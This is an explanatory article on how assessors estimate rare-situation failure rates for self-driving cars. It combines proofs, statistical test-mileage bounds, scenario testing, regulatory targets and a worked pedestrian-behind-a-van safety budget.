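# Estimating how often self-driving cars fail in rare situations: combining proofs and statistical bounds with simulation and road tests

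## The failure rate to be shown, and the two kinds of evidence for it

In a self-driving car, sensors and computers do all the driving. Such cars already carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo, the industry leader, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports a total of more than 200 million driverless miles.

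Serious collisions are so rare per mile that a company with a new version of its software cannot wait for enough of them to measure their rate. Its engineers also cannot prove the whole system correct, because much of it consists of neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. An assessor therefore has to estimate the failure rate from partial evidence, combining proofs about the parts that allow them with tests of the rest in a defensible way. Much of the difficulty comes from rare driving situations, where the system has had the least training and the assessor has the least data.

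### The parts of the driving system

Engineers have traditionally built the driving system as a chain of five stages, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Sensing collects raw data from cameras and other instruments, and the system also compares this data with a map to find its position. Perception turns the data into a description of the surroundings, such as a cyclist, a kerb and a van moving at 20 mph. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning uses the description and forecasts to choose the vehicle's path and speed. Control converts the chosen path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

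Companies disagree about which sensors to use. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's robotaxis use cameras alone. Waymo's cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, its lidar measures three-dimensional shape by bouncing laser light off objects, and its radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust that would obscure a camera's view.

Engineers use machine learning most consistently for perception, and *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) reports that almost every perception system now relies on it. Prediction and planning once contained far more hand-written rules, but learned models have been replacing them. Tesla went furthest in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network in that version replaced thousands of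 lines of code between the camera images and the controls.

That is an end-to-end system in the strict sense. Engineers train everything between the sensor data and the driving command together, so an error in the final driving adjusts every layer, back to the ones nearest the camera. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term overloaded, since many systems described this way keep structured intermediate results such as maps of occupied space. Waymo's system is one of these intermediate designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses the sensor data into a list of objects, a slower vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) for unusual scenes, and a decoder that turns the output of both into predictions and trajectories. Training signals pass back through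 all three. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, cited in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, regards "end-to-end" as a training strategy, not an architecture.

The distinction matters to an assessor because a readable intermediate result can be tested. Engineers who know which objects were in a scene can check whether perception listed them, but they can't do this with a network that outputs only steering commands. Waymo uses this argument against "pure" end-to-end systems. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standard Waymo recommends also favours the company with the longest record.

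The difficulty is still real. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) had staff at one car maker rate twelve open questions about testing. The two rated highest, both at 4.4 out of 5, were how end-to-end design changes validation and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. Only five people took part, so the scores are weak evidence. The literature search that followed is stronger evidence. It found sixteen relevant papers on the design question, all mainly about generating dangerous scenarios, and one on completeness.

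### Rare situations and rare failures

A corner case is a rare driving situation, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, in which the system may fail. BSI, the British standards body, uses the term only for combinations of rare values, and its *Edge case* (2022) defines a single rare value as an edge case. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that authors often treat the two terms as synonyms. The broad sense is the useful one for estimating a failure rate, because a collision counts the same under either name.

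Some situations are rare because they involve a rare object, such as Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead. The lanes past it may be physically clear, but the sensible response may still be to turn round. In other cases every element is ordinary and only the combination is unusual. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer with about thirty years in self-driving safety, gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Road users also do rare things, such as cutting across three lanes of a freeway at once. The problem can also be in the sensor, such as when overexposure washes out a large part of the camera image.

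It is less clear whose definition of "rare" to use. Schmidt and colleagues measure rarity against the training data, so a situation that is common on the road is still a corner case if the data contain practically nothing like it. They note that one earlier taxonomy lists traffic jams as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that drive themselves under limited conditions work only in traffic jams. Koopman takes a similar but broader view, that any mistake a self-driving car makes, unless caused by an equipment defect, shows that it met an edge case. This rule is useful for engineers who might otherwise dismiss an incident, but it is less useful for estimating a failure rate, because the assessor must also recognise and count the times the car handled the same situation well.

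A rare situation is different from a rare failure. Burning vehicles are rare on the road, but the software might mishandle every one it meets, or none. The same software might misread an ordinary pedestrian in daylight once in many millions of occasions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites an old study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one of those improves safety almost not at all, while fixing a fault that causes a failure every five years improves it a good deal. A long list of corner cases found and repaired is therefore weak evidence of a low failure rate.

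### From situations to a rate

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and hours, in which engineers designed the system to drive. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its wording from the industry standard SAE J3016. A concept paper by the standards organisation ASAM gives the example of a system restricted to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. Pedestrians seldom step out from behind parked vans there, so the choice of ODD already determines much of which situations matter. The operational distribution describes how often each situation occurs in real driving within the ODD. It can differ greatly between two cities that fit the same ODD, for example if many more people cross the street after dark in one of them.

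An encounter is one occurrence of a given kind of situation and is the unit of testing. The failure probability per encounter is the chance that the system fails in one encounter of a given kind. The failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated severity per mile or per hour. The assessor has to state the severity because "failure" in this literature can mean anything from a death to a near miss or a human taking over the controls.

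Zhao and colleagues link these quantities by the law of total probability. Sort all encounters into kinds numbered 1 to *n*. Let $w_i$ be the share of encounters that belong to kind *i*, and $\theta_i$ the failure probability within that kind. The overall failure probability per encounter is then

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta_i .$$

To get a failure rate per mile, replace each share $w_i$ with the number of encounters of that kind per mile. Some invented figures show how the sum behaves:

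| Kind of encounter | Share of encounters | Failure probability within the kind | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98.99% | 1 in 100 million | 1.0 in 100 million |
| Difficult | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1.0 in 100 million |
| Very rare | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 in 100 million |

The total failure rate is about 12 in 100 million encounters, and the very rare kind of encounter accounts for more than four-fifths of it. Yet a random sample of 10,000 encounters would contain only about one of that kind.

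The formula is simple but easy to misuse. The kinds must not overlap, or the same collision is counted twice. They must also cover every situation, because any kind left out counts as zero. Each $\theta_i$ is an average over all the variations within a kind, weighted by how often each occurs on the road. Test designers usually pick the harder variations on purpose, so the average is wrong unless they correct for that. The shares also drift as new roads and roadworks change the operational distribution, even when the software stays the same.

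### A pedestrian behind a van

In an example with invented numbers, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at night, into the path of a self-driving car whose operational design domain (ODD) includes city streets after dark. The car meets this situation once per 10,000 miles. The company's target for all serious collisions is 1 in 10 million miles, and it allots a tenth of that rate, or 1 in 100 million miles, to this situation. The car will meet the situation 10,000 times in 100 million miles, so the permitted failure probability is 1 in 10,000 encounters.

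The permitted failure probability depends on how often the situation occurs, which is itself an estimate. If pedestrians actually step out once per 1,000 miles, the permitted probability falls to 1 in 100,000. It also depends on how an encounter is defined. An assessor who counts every pedestrian who emerges from behind a van, even those far ahead, will record many more encounters, most of them harmless, and must then require a lower failure probability in each.

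A real collision shows how hard these definitions can be to apply. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the notice of investigation from NHTSA (2026), the American road-safety regulator, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. But according to preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal investigator, the student got out of the last of five queueing cars and crossed between it and the car in front (summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). Whether the collision counts as "pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle" depends on how the assessor defined that category.

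It is also unclear whether the collision counts as a failure. The child's injuries were minor, so it probably doesn't count under a target for serious collisions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by the company's own model an attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That wording leaves open whether a careful driver would have passed a school at 17 mph at drop-off time. Schmidt and colleagues use nearly the same case, children who may appear from between parked cars, as an example of a risk that better perception of the current image cannot remove, because the car has to slow down before any child is visible.

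### Proof and test

Analytic evidence consists of mathematically derived limits. For the invented pedestrian, suppose that the perception system detects the person by a certain distance, that the brakes deliver at least a certain deceleration, and that nobody steps out faster than a certain speed. The equations of motion then determine whether a given planning rule always stops the car in time. The conclusion holds for every street and every van that meets the assumptions, including combinations nobody has tried. The theorem is still true on an icy road, but it doesn't apply there because the brakes deliver less than the assumed deceleration.

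Proofs of this sort suit small, explicit pieces of software, which is one attraction of the "doer/checker" design in slides by Koopman (2018). In this design, a learned component proposes what to do, and a simple checker, written as traditional software, is solely responsible for safety. Waymo's cars have a similar, separate layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. But Waymo describes that layer as AI-based, so a proof about a simple checker would not automatically apply to it.

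Empirical evidence comes from running the system on public roads, on a test track or in a simulator. Its great advantage is that nobody has to list the relevant assumptions beforehand. If headlight glare makes the perception network fail in a way no engineer foresaw, a test that includes glare can reveal the problem. A simulated test can do so only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the glare.

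Road testing is limited partly by how few tests it provides. Encountering the hypothetical pedestrian 10,000 times would take 100 million miles of driving, about half of Waymo's driverless record, and a car that fails exactly as often as permitted would fail once on average over that distance. Companies also update their software along the way, so the early miles may come from a version no longer in use.

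The choice of tests sets another limit. Zhao and colleagues compare ordinary driving with a test programme that splits its tests equally among *n* kinds of situation, and ask which is more likely to find a fault confined to one kind. Equal splitting gives that kind 1/*n* of the tests, while ordinary driving gives it its share of encounters on the road. With a hundred kinds, equal splitting is more likely to find the fault only if the faulty kind makes up less than 1% of encounters. This assumes that, within the faulty kind, a test of either sort is equally likely to hit the fault. Neither method is better in general, and an assessor who does not know where the faults are cannot know which would do better.

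Neither testing nor proof is enough alone. Zhao and colleagues consider the reliability that self-driving cars need to be beyond what testing alone can demonstrate, and a proof about braking can't establish how often perception detects a person in a dark coat beside a dark van. If the proof is sound and the software follows the planning rule, the car can hit the hypothetical pedestrian only when one of the proof's assumptions fails. The probability of a collision is then no greater than the probability of such a failure, so the permitted 1 in 10,000 becomes a limit on how often perception may report the pedestrian too late, the brakes may fall short, or the person may move faster than the proof allows. Engineers can test each of these separately, and most of the tests don't need a collision or even a moving car.

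## Setting a target and counting the test driving it needs

The invented company in the pedestrian example aims for no more than one serious collision per 10 million miles. A real company has to justify its number, and most justifications start from human driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, puts the American rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. That average includes bad drivers. Alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Removing the alcohol-related share would lower the rate to about 0.64. This estimate is crude, since some of those crashes would have happened with a sober driver and the miles driven drunk stay in the total. It still shows that matching a careful driver's safety is a much harder target than matching the average driver's.

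The company must also choose which harm to count. For the same year, Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and many crashes go unreported. Because crashes are more common than deaths, a company can measure its crash rate long before its death rate, but a lower crash rate doesn't necessarily mean a lower death rate.

### What standards and law require

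ISO 21448 is the international standard for dangers that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when the car's perception system misses an object. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company applies it. The company first sets an acceptance criterion, the level of risk it can defend as reasonable. It then derives a validation target, the test result that would show the system meets the criterion.

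The standard lets the company set the target and lists principles for choosing it. The company can reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or add almost nothing to the death rate of the age group least likely to die. It can also show that the system prevents more harm than it causes, or that it is at least as safe as comparable existing systems. These principles can lead to very different targets for the same car.

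One worked example in the standard sets a target for automatic emergency braking, which sometimes brakes for nothing and may get the car hit from behind. Such false braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The benchmark is the total distance driven in a country in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions that year. It is strict in that most false braking doesn't end in a collision, but lenient in that emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision included in the count.

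Betschinske and colleagues find no accepted amount of test driving for self-driving cars. A draft specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars that can hand control back to a human need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems. But the calculation used for driver assistance gives an infeasible distance for more automated cars, so the draft's advice can't have come from that calculation. UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), also sets no numerical pass mark.

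The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set the acceptance criteria, and a footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value that "could be considered". Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an equally acceptable risk.

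Converting a rate per hour to a rate per mile requires an average speed. At 25 mph, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, and at 50 mph it equals 0.2. The indicative value is therefore stricter per mile for a motorway coach than for a city taxi. It is also hard to check in service. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March 2026 without changing the footnote, describes a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year under the small-series scheme. If 1,500 vehicles ran day and night for a year at exactly the indicative rate, they would cause 1.3 deaths on average, with a 27% chance of none.

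The 2022 regulation also includes a test that closely resembles the invented pedestrian example. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 60 km/h could therefore pass even if it hit the person at 40 km/h (25 mph), which could easily be a serious collision under the invented company's target. The Waymo car in Santa Monica slowed by about 11 mph (18 km/h), so it may have narrowly failed the European test, even though the child's injuries were minor. Passing the test is therefore poor evidence about how often a car will have serious collisions.

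The United Nations rules are newer and set no single figure. A UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026 as a global technical regulation and a parallel UN regulation (law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

The global text relies on a safety case instead of one performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The January draft called for systems at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported. The parallel regulation is not yet in force, although headlines in June announced that the rules had passed. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than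 a fifth of them do. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard, the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". Nobody publishes a collision rate for such drivers, so an assessor has to estimate one before any calculation can start.

### Miles without a failure

Suppose that a car fails with probability $p$ in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without failing is $(1-p)^n$. An assessor who wants a car this bad to pass with probability at most $\delta$ needs

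$$(1-p)^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so the car must drive about $3/p$ miles without a failure before the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below $p$. The 95% means that the procedure passes a car with a failure rate of $p$ or higher at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular car meets the target, which would also depend on what the assessor knew beforehand. Good prior evidence can shorten the test.

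Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement depends heavily on the confidence level. It falls to 64 million miles at 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, and rises to 422 million at 99%. Waymo's driverless total has since passed 200 million miles, so 275 million no longer looks impossible, at least for a company with a large fleet already in service.

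A company planning a failure-free test needs a car far safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A car that is exactly as safe as required passes only 5% of the time, one twice as safe passes 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe passes 74% of the time.

### When failures occur

The assessor can instead allow a few failures and demand more miles. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. To allow up to $k$ failures, the assessor chooses $n$ so that

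$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!} \le \delta, \qquad \lambda = pn .$$

With $k=0$, this formula reduces to the failure-free one. The table shows its results at 95% confidence for the invented pedestrian example, in which the company allows one serious collision per 100 million miles, or one per 10,000 encounters.

| Failures allowed | Miles needed | Encounters needed | Chance that a car twice as safe as required passes |
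|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 474 million | 47,400 | 31% |
| 3 | 775 million | 77,500 | 46% |
| 10 | 1.7 billion | 170,000 | 77% |

The assessor must choose the row before testing starts. Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a failed test. Suppose a company plans a test that allows no failures, sees one, and continues to 474 million miles, the distance required when one failure is allowed. A car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions raise it more. Statisticians can design tests that allow repeated looks at the data, but they have to build in the correction from the start.

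The same formula gives limits for existing data. By the end of 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, and two of their crashes had involved injury, a rate of 154 per 100 million miles. The 95% upper bound is 484, and the corresponding lower bound is 27. The human figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles lies well inside that range, even allowing for the slight difference between counting injuries and counting crashes, so the data could not show whether the cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

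### Showing an improvement on human drivers

A company usually wants to claim that its car is better than a human driver, and this takes much more driving. Let $\lambda_0$ be the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the lower rate that the company expects of its car. Kalra and Paddock use the approximation

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of declaring an improvement that doesn't exist, and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of missing a real one. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 0.842 for $\beta = 0.2$.

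If the car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, the formula gives 11 billion miles. Accepting an even chance of missing the improvement reduces this to 5 billion. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so smaller improvements take much more driving to prove. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Just measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths at the human rate.

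Less severe outcomes require far fewer test miles. Showing the same 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. This is the strongest practical reason to measure these outcomes, although a company that does so still has to argue separately that deaths will fall.

All these distances rest on the assumption that the human rate is known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Unreported crashes make the comparison more uncertain, and allowing for that uncertainty would raise the mileage further.

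### What the bounds assume

The system must stay the same throughout the test. Under a strict reading, every software update would restart the count unless the company can show that the update didn't make the car worse.

The Poisson model also assumes that every mile has the same chance of failure, independent of the other miles. If a hundred cars pass the same badly lit junction every night, one fault may cause several similar collisions there and none elsewhere. Deaths are not independent either, because one crash can kill several people, so counts of fatal crashes fit the model better than counts of deaths.

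Finally, the test conditions must match those in which the company will use the car. Suppose that pedestrians step out half as often on the invented company's test routes as they do in its service area. Three hundred million miles would then contain 15,000 encounters instead of 30,000, and the bound would be one failure in 5,000 encounters, twice the permitted rate. The company couldn't detect the mistake from its test record. Zhao and colleagues consider the simple models useful approximations even though software and roads change, but more test miles don't reduce the error from a poor match.

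Having a human ready to take over during tests also makes collisions harder to count. When the human intervenes, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise and judge whether it would have collided.

### Why very low rates escape testing

The idea that testing can't establish extremely low failure rates is older than self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1993 article by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two researchers in software reliability, whose argument is easy to reproduce. Suppose that an assessor starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for $n$ miles without failing. The chance that it runs for another $m$ miles without failing is

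$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda m}\, n e^{-\lambda n}\, d\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

After a clean test, the chance of at least one such failure over a further distance as long as the test is one half. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each cover 30,000 miles a year drives 300 million miles in total, so a clean test of 300 million miles would leave even odds of at least one such failure in the fleet's first year. The starting assumption is debatable. An assessor with good reasons to expect a low failure rate would calculate a lower chance of failure, but that result would depend in large part on those reasons rather than on the test.

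Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They also argued that engineers can't avoid the testing by combining two moderately reliable systems and assuming that both will almost never fail together. This works only if the two fail independently. They argued that experiments can't justify that assumption at very low failure rates, because checking for joint failures takes as much testing as the original problem.

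### Thirty thousand pedestrians

In the invented pedestrian example, cars would have to cover 300 million miles of ordinary driving without a serious collision of this kind. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take almost 14 years. A test crew that can stage an encounter with a dummy pedestrian every five minutes would need 2,500 hours for 30,000 encounters, or about three and a half months of continuous work on one track.

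Staging encounters reduces the driving only because it skips the 10,000 miles between one encounter and the next. But the company then has to know how often the encounter really happens. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the company assumed, the crew must stage 300,000 encounters. Ordinary driving would still take 300 million miles, because the car meets pedestrians at their true rate without anyone having to estimate it.

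The staged encounters also have to vary as real ones do. Suppose 1 in 100 real pedestrians steps out so close that the car always hits them at a dangerous speed, and the crew never tests that distance. The car could pass all 30,000 tests and still have a true failure probability of at least 1 in 100, which is 100 times what the company permits.

Dividing the target also increases the test driving needed. Showing that the cars meet the company's limit for all serious collisions takes 30 million failure-free miles. The limit for this one situation is ten times lower, so showing that the cars meet it takes 300 million. A separate target for the pedestrian therefore makes sense if the company can stage the encounter or prove something about it, but not if ordinary driving is the only test available.

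### Random driving or chosen scenarios

Staging encounters is a form of scenario-based testing, in which engineers choose the situations instead of waiting for them to occur in traffic. Zhao and colleagues use a model to compare equal splitting with ordinary driving, and the same model shows how much danger remains after each kind of test.

Suppose that the system has one fault, which causes a failure in a share $q$ of random encounters. If testing reveals the fault, engineers remove it completely without creating another. After $t$ random tests the expected failure probability is

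$$q(1-q)^t .$$

For chosen scenarios, let $t_i$ be the number of tests of kind $i$, and $d_i$ the chance that one of them reveals the fault. The expected failure probability is then

$$q\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-d_i)^{t_i}.$$

The following invented figures compare the two methods for 100,000 tests. The chosen scenarios include 1,000 tests of each of 100 kinds of situation. Only one kind contains the fault, and a test of that kind is equally likely to hit the fault under either method.

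| | Fault in a rare kind | Fault in a common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters on the road | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Failure probability within the kind | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Failures per million encounters before testing | 0.2 | 100 |
| Chance that random driving finds the fault | 2% | Over 99.99% |
| Chance that chosen scenarios find it | 86% | 39% |
| Failures per million expected after random driving | 0.196 | 0.005 |
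| Failures per million expected after chosen scenarios | 0.027 | 61 |

Chosen scenarios work much better for the rare kind, where random driving produces only about ten relevant tests, but random driving works better for the common kind, where it produces about 20,000. The common fault matters far more because it causes 500 times as many failures. A company that used only chosen scenarios, spread evenly, would seriously risk releasing the car with its worst fault unfixed.

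In practice, engineers don't have to spread their tests evenly, and the model allows for them trying to pick variations that are more likely to cause trouble. If a fault is spread across all kinds of situation, testing chosen scenarios is more effective than random driving whenever a chosen scenario is more likely to reveal the fault than a random encounter is. Whether engineers' choices meet that condition is an empirical question, and their intuition about what is difficult for a person may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a neural network.

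Finding faults also differs from estimating a failure rate. Companies often report scenario coverage, the share of listed situations that they have tested. Zhao and colleagues point out that even complete coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. Coverage also depends partly on how engineers divide up continuous quantities. Grouping pedestrians by distance in steps of five metres gives fewer categories to test than steps of one metre, so switching to the wider steps can raise coverage without any change in the car or the tests.

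The failure rate also depends on each kind's share of encounters on the road. Suppose the car passes all 100,000 tests, 1,000 of each kind, and the tests within each kind vary as encounters do in traffic. At 95% confidence, any one kind could still have a failure probability of about 3 in 1,000. If all kinds are equally common, the overall bound is 3 in 100,000, the same as for 100,000 random tests. If one kind makes up a fifth of encounters, the bound is 6 in 10,000, twenty times weaker, even though coverage is 100% in both cases.

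## Dividing the target between perception, planning and other causes

In the invented pedestrian example, the car may have a serious collision in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. That limit applies to the whole car, so the engineers responsible for perception, planning, brakes and software can't work from it until someone decides how much of it each group may use.

### Adding up the ways a proof can fail

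Suppose the engineers have proved that the planner avoids every serious collision in this situation as long as certain assumptions hold. A serious collision then requires at least one assumption to fail. If $F_i$ is the event that assumption $i$ fails during an encounter, then

$$P(\text{collision}) \le P(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } F_m) \le \sum_{i=1}^{m} P(F_i).$$

The company can therefore give each assumption its own allowance. If the allowances add up to no more than 1 in 10,000, and each assumption stays within its own, the car meets its limit. The invented company divides its ten permitted failures per 100,000 encounters as follows:

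| Cause | Allowance per 100,000 encounters | Failure-free encounters needed (95% confidence) | Cheaper source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or missed detection | 5 | 60,000 | Recorded sensor data |
| Pedestrian behaves outside the assumed range | 3 | 100,000 | Roadside cameras |
| Brakes or road grip fall short | 1 | 300,000 | Brake tests and grip measurements from ordinary cars |
| Software departs from the proved design | 1 | 300,000 | Code analysis and automated runs on a computer |

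The causes don't have to be independent for the sum to work as an upper bound. Heavy rain might hide the pedestrian and make the road slippery at the same time, and the sum then counts one bad encounter twice and overstates the risk. It also counts every failed assumption as a collision, although weak brakes do no harm when the pedestrian is still far away. The sum can understate the risk only if the proof contains a mistake, the list omits an assumption or one of the estimates is too low.

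Each allowance is smaller than the total limit, so every row of the table requires more encounters than the 30,000 needed to test the whole car. Combining four claims that each have 95% confidence also lowers the guaranteed confidence to 80%. To claim the total with 95% confidence, the company could test each assumption at 98.75%, which raises the number of encounters needed for detection from 60,000 to about 88,000.

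Dividing the target lets the company use cheaper data. It can film people stepping out from behind parked vans without a self-driving car, and it can run a new version of the perception software on old recordings overnight. The price of each kind of data should also influence the split. If one test of cause $i$ costs $c_i$, confirming all the allowances costs least when each one is proportional to $\sqrt{c_i}$. By that rule, the invented split is the cheapest if one detection test costs 25 times as much as one brake test and about 2.8 times as much as one filmed pedestrian.

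Cost alone can't determine how to divide the target, because the allowance for pedestrian behaviour also depends on how the car drives. If the planner assumes that people may run out faster, fewer people will exceed the assumed speed, but the car has to pass every parked van more slowly. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, gives nearly the same example. On a residential road with parked vehicles on both sides, the safest car would crawl along in case a child on an electric bike shot out, and it would block the traffic. Mobileye wants regulators to decide how to balance safety against traffic flow.

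Mobileye sets separate failure targets for perception and planning. Its planning target is zero, which is possible because it counts only accidents that its car causes. The invented company's target covers all serious collisions, whoever is to blame, so hitting a pedestrian who runs faster than the planner assumed still counts against it.

### Which perception errors matter

Developers often measure perception by its average accuracy, such as the share of pedestrians it finds across a large set of images. The pedestrian budget instead requires the probability that perception reports the pedestrian too late for the planner to stop the car.

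Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and two detectors each miss the pedestrian in 10% of the images. The first misses the pedestrian in every tenth image, which delays braking by at most a tenth of a second. The second misses the pedestrian in ten images in a row, during which a car at 25 mph travels 11 metres. Only the second is likely to cause a collision, although both have the same average accuracy.

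How much a perception error matters also depends on distance and on how the error affects the plan. Failing to see someone 80 metres away is harmless if the car needs only 30 metres to stop and perception finds the person before the car gets that close. A sideways error of half a metre can make a pedestrian in the road appear to be on the pavement, while confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist may change nothing if the planner brakes for both.

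Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. This definition fits the budget well, but it makes the error rate depend on the rest of the car. A one-second gap in detection that causes a crash at 30 mph may be harmless at 10 mph, so a planner that drives faster can raise the perception failure rate without any change to perception. A safer requirement specifies the perception performance the planner depends on, such as how soon perception must report a person who becomes visible and how accurate the reported position must be. Engineers then have to recheck the requirement whenever they change the planner.

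Perception can also report a pedestrian who isn't there. The planner's proof may still hold, but the car brakes unnecessarily and another driver may hit it from behind. The budget for real pedestrians does not include these collisions, so the company has to count them in another part of the target.

### An argument that multiplies

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, worked through a deliberately simple case. A car drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road on which stationary objects occasionally appear. Its perception system repeatedly estimates the distance to the nearest object, and the car brakes fully once an estimate falls below a threshold $c$. The threshold is longer than the braking distance, so the system produces several estimates $D_1, \dots, D_k$ while there is still time to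 stop. The car hits the object only if every one of them is too long:

$$P(\text{hit}) \le P(D_1 > c \text{ and} \dots \text{and } D_k > c) \le \min_j P(D_j > c).$$

The last step assumes the worst about repeated looks, that if the system gets an object wrong once, it may get it wrong every time. If each of ten looks fails for 1 in 1,000 objects, the bound on all ten failing is still 1 in 1,000. If the looks were independent, all ten would fail for only 1 in $10^{30}$ objects. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume independence only to prove that a system is unsafe. They expect successive errors to occur together, so if even the independent calculation gives too many collisions, the system misses its target.

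Multiplying the bound by the number of objects per kilometre gives a limit on collisions per kilometre. If the road has fewer than one object per 100 km, and the car misses fewer than one object in 1,000, it hits fewer than one object per 100,000 km. The chance that at least one of these two claims is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, as in the pedestrian budget.

They also calculated how much data a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres would require at 90% confidence. They set limits of one object per 1,000 km and one miss per 1,000 objects, and assumed that the true rates were half those limits. In that case, 15,922 perception samples and about 26,498 km of surveyed road would give each test an 80% chance of success. Testing the whole car on the road, with one collision allowed, would take about 3.9 million km.

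Dividing the target greatly reduces the data needed here, but increases it in the pedestrian budget, because this argument multiplies two numbers while the budget adds four. Each factor can be a thousand times larger than the product, and large probabilities take little data to measure. The multiplication doesn't require independence, because the miss probability already refers to cases in which an object is present. The invented company saves data in the same way when it stages encounters instead of driving 10,000 miles to each one. Both methods share a weakness, which here means that the objects in the perception test must resemble those on the road.

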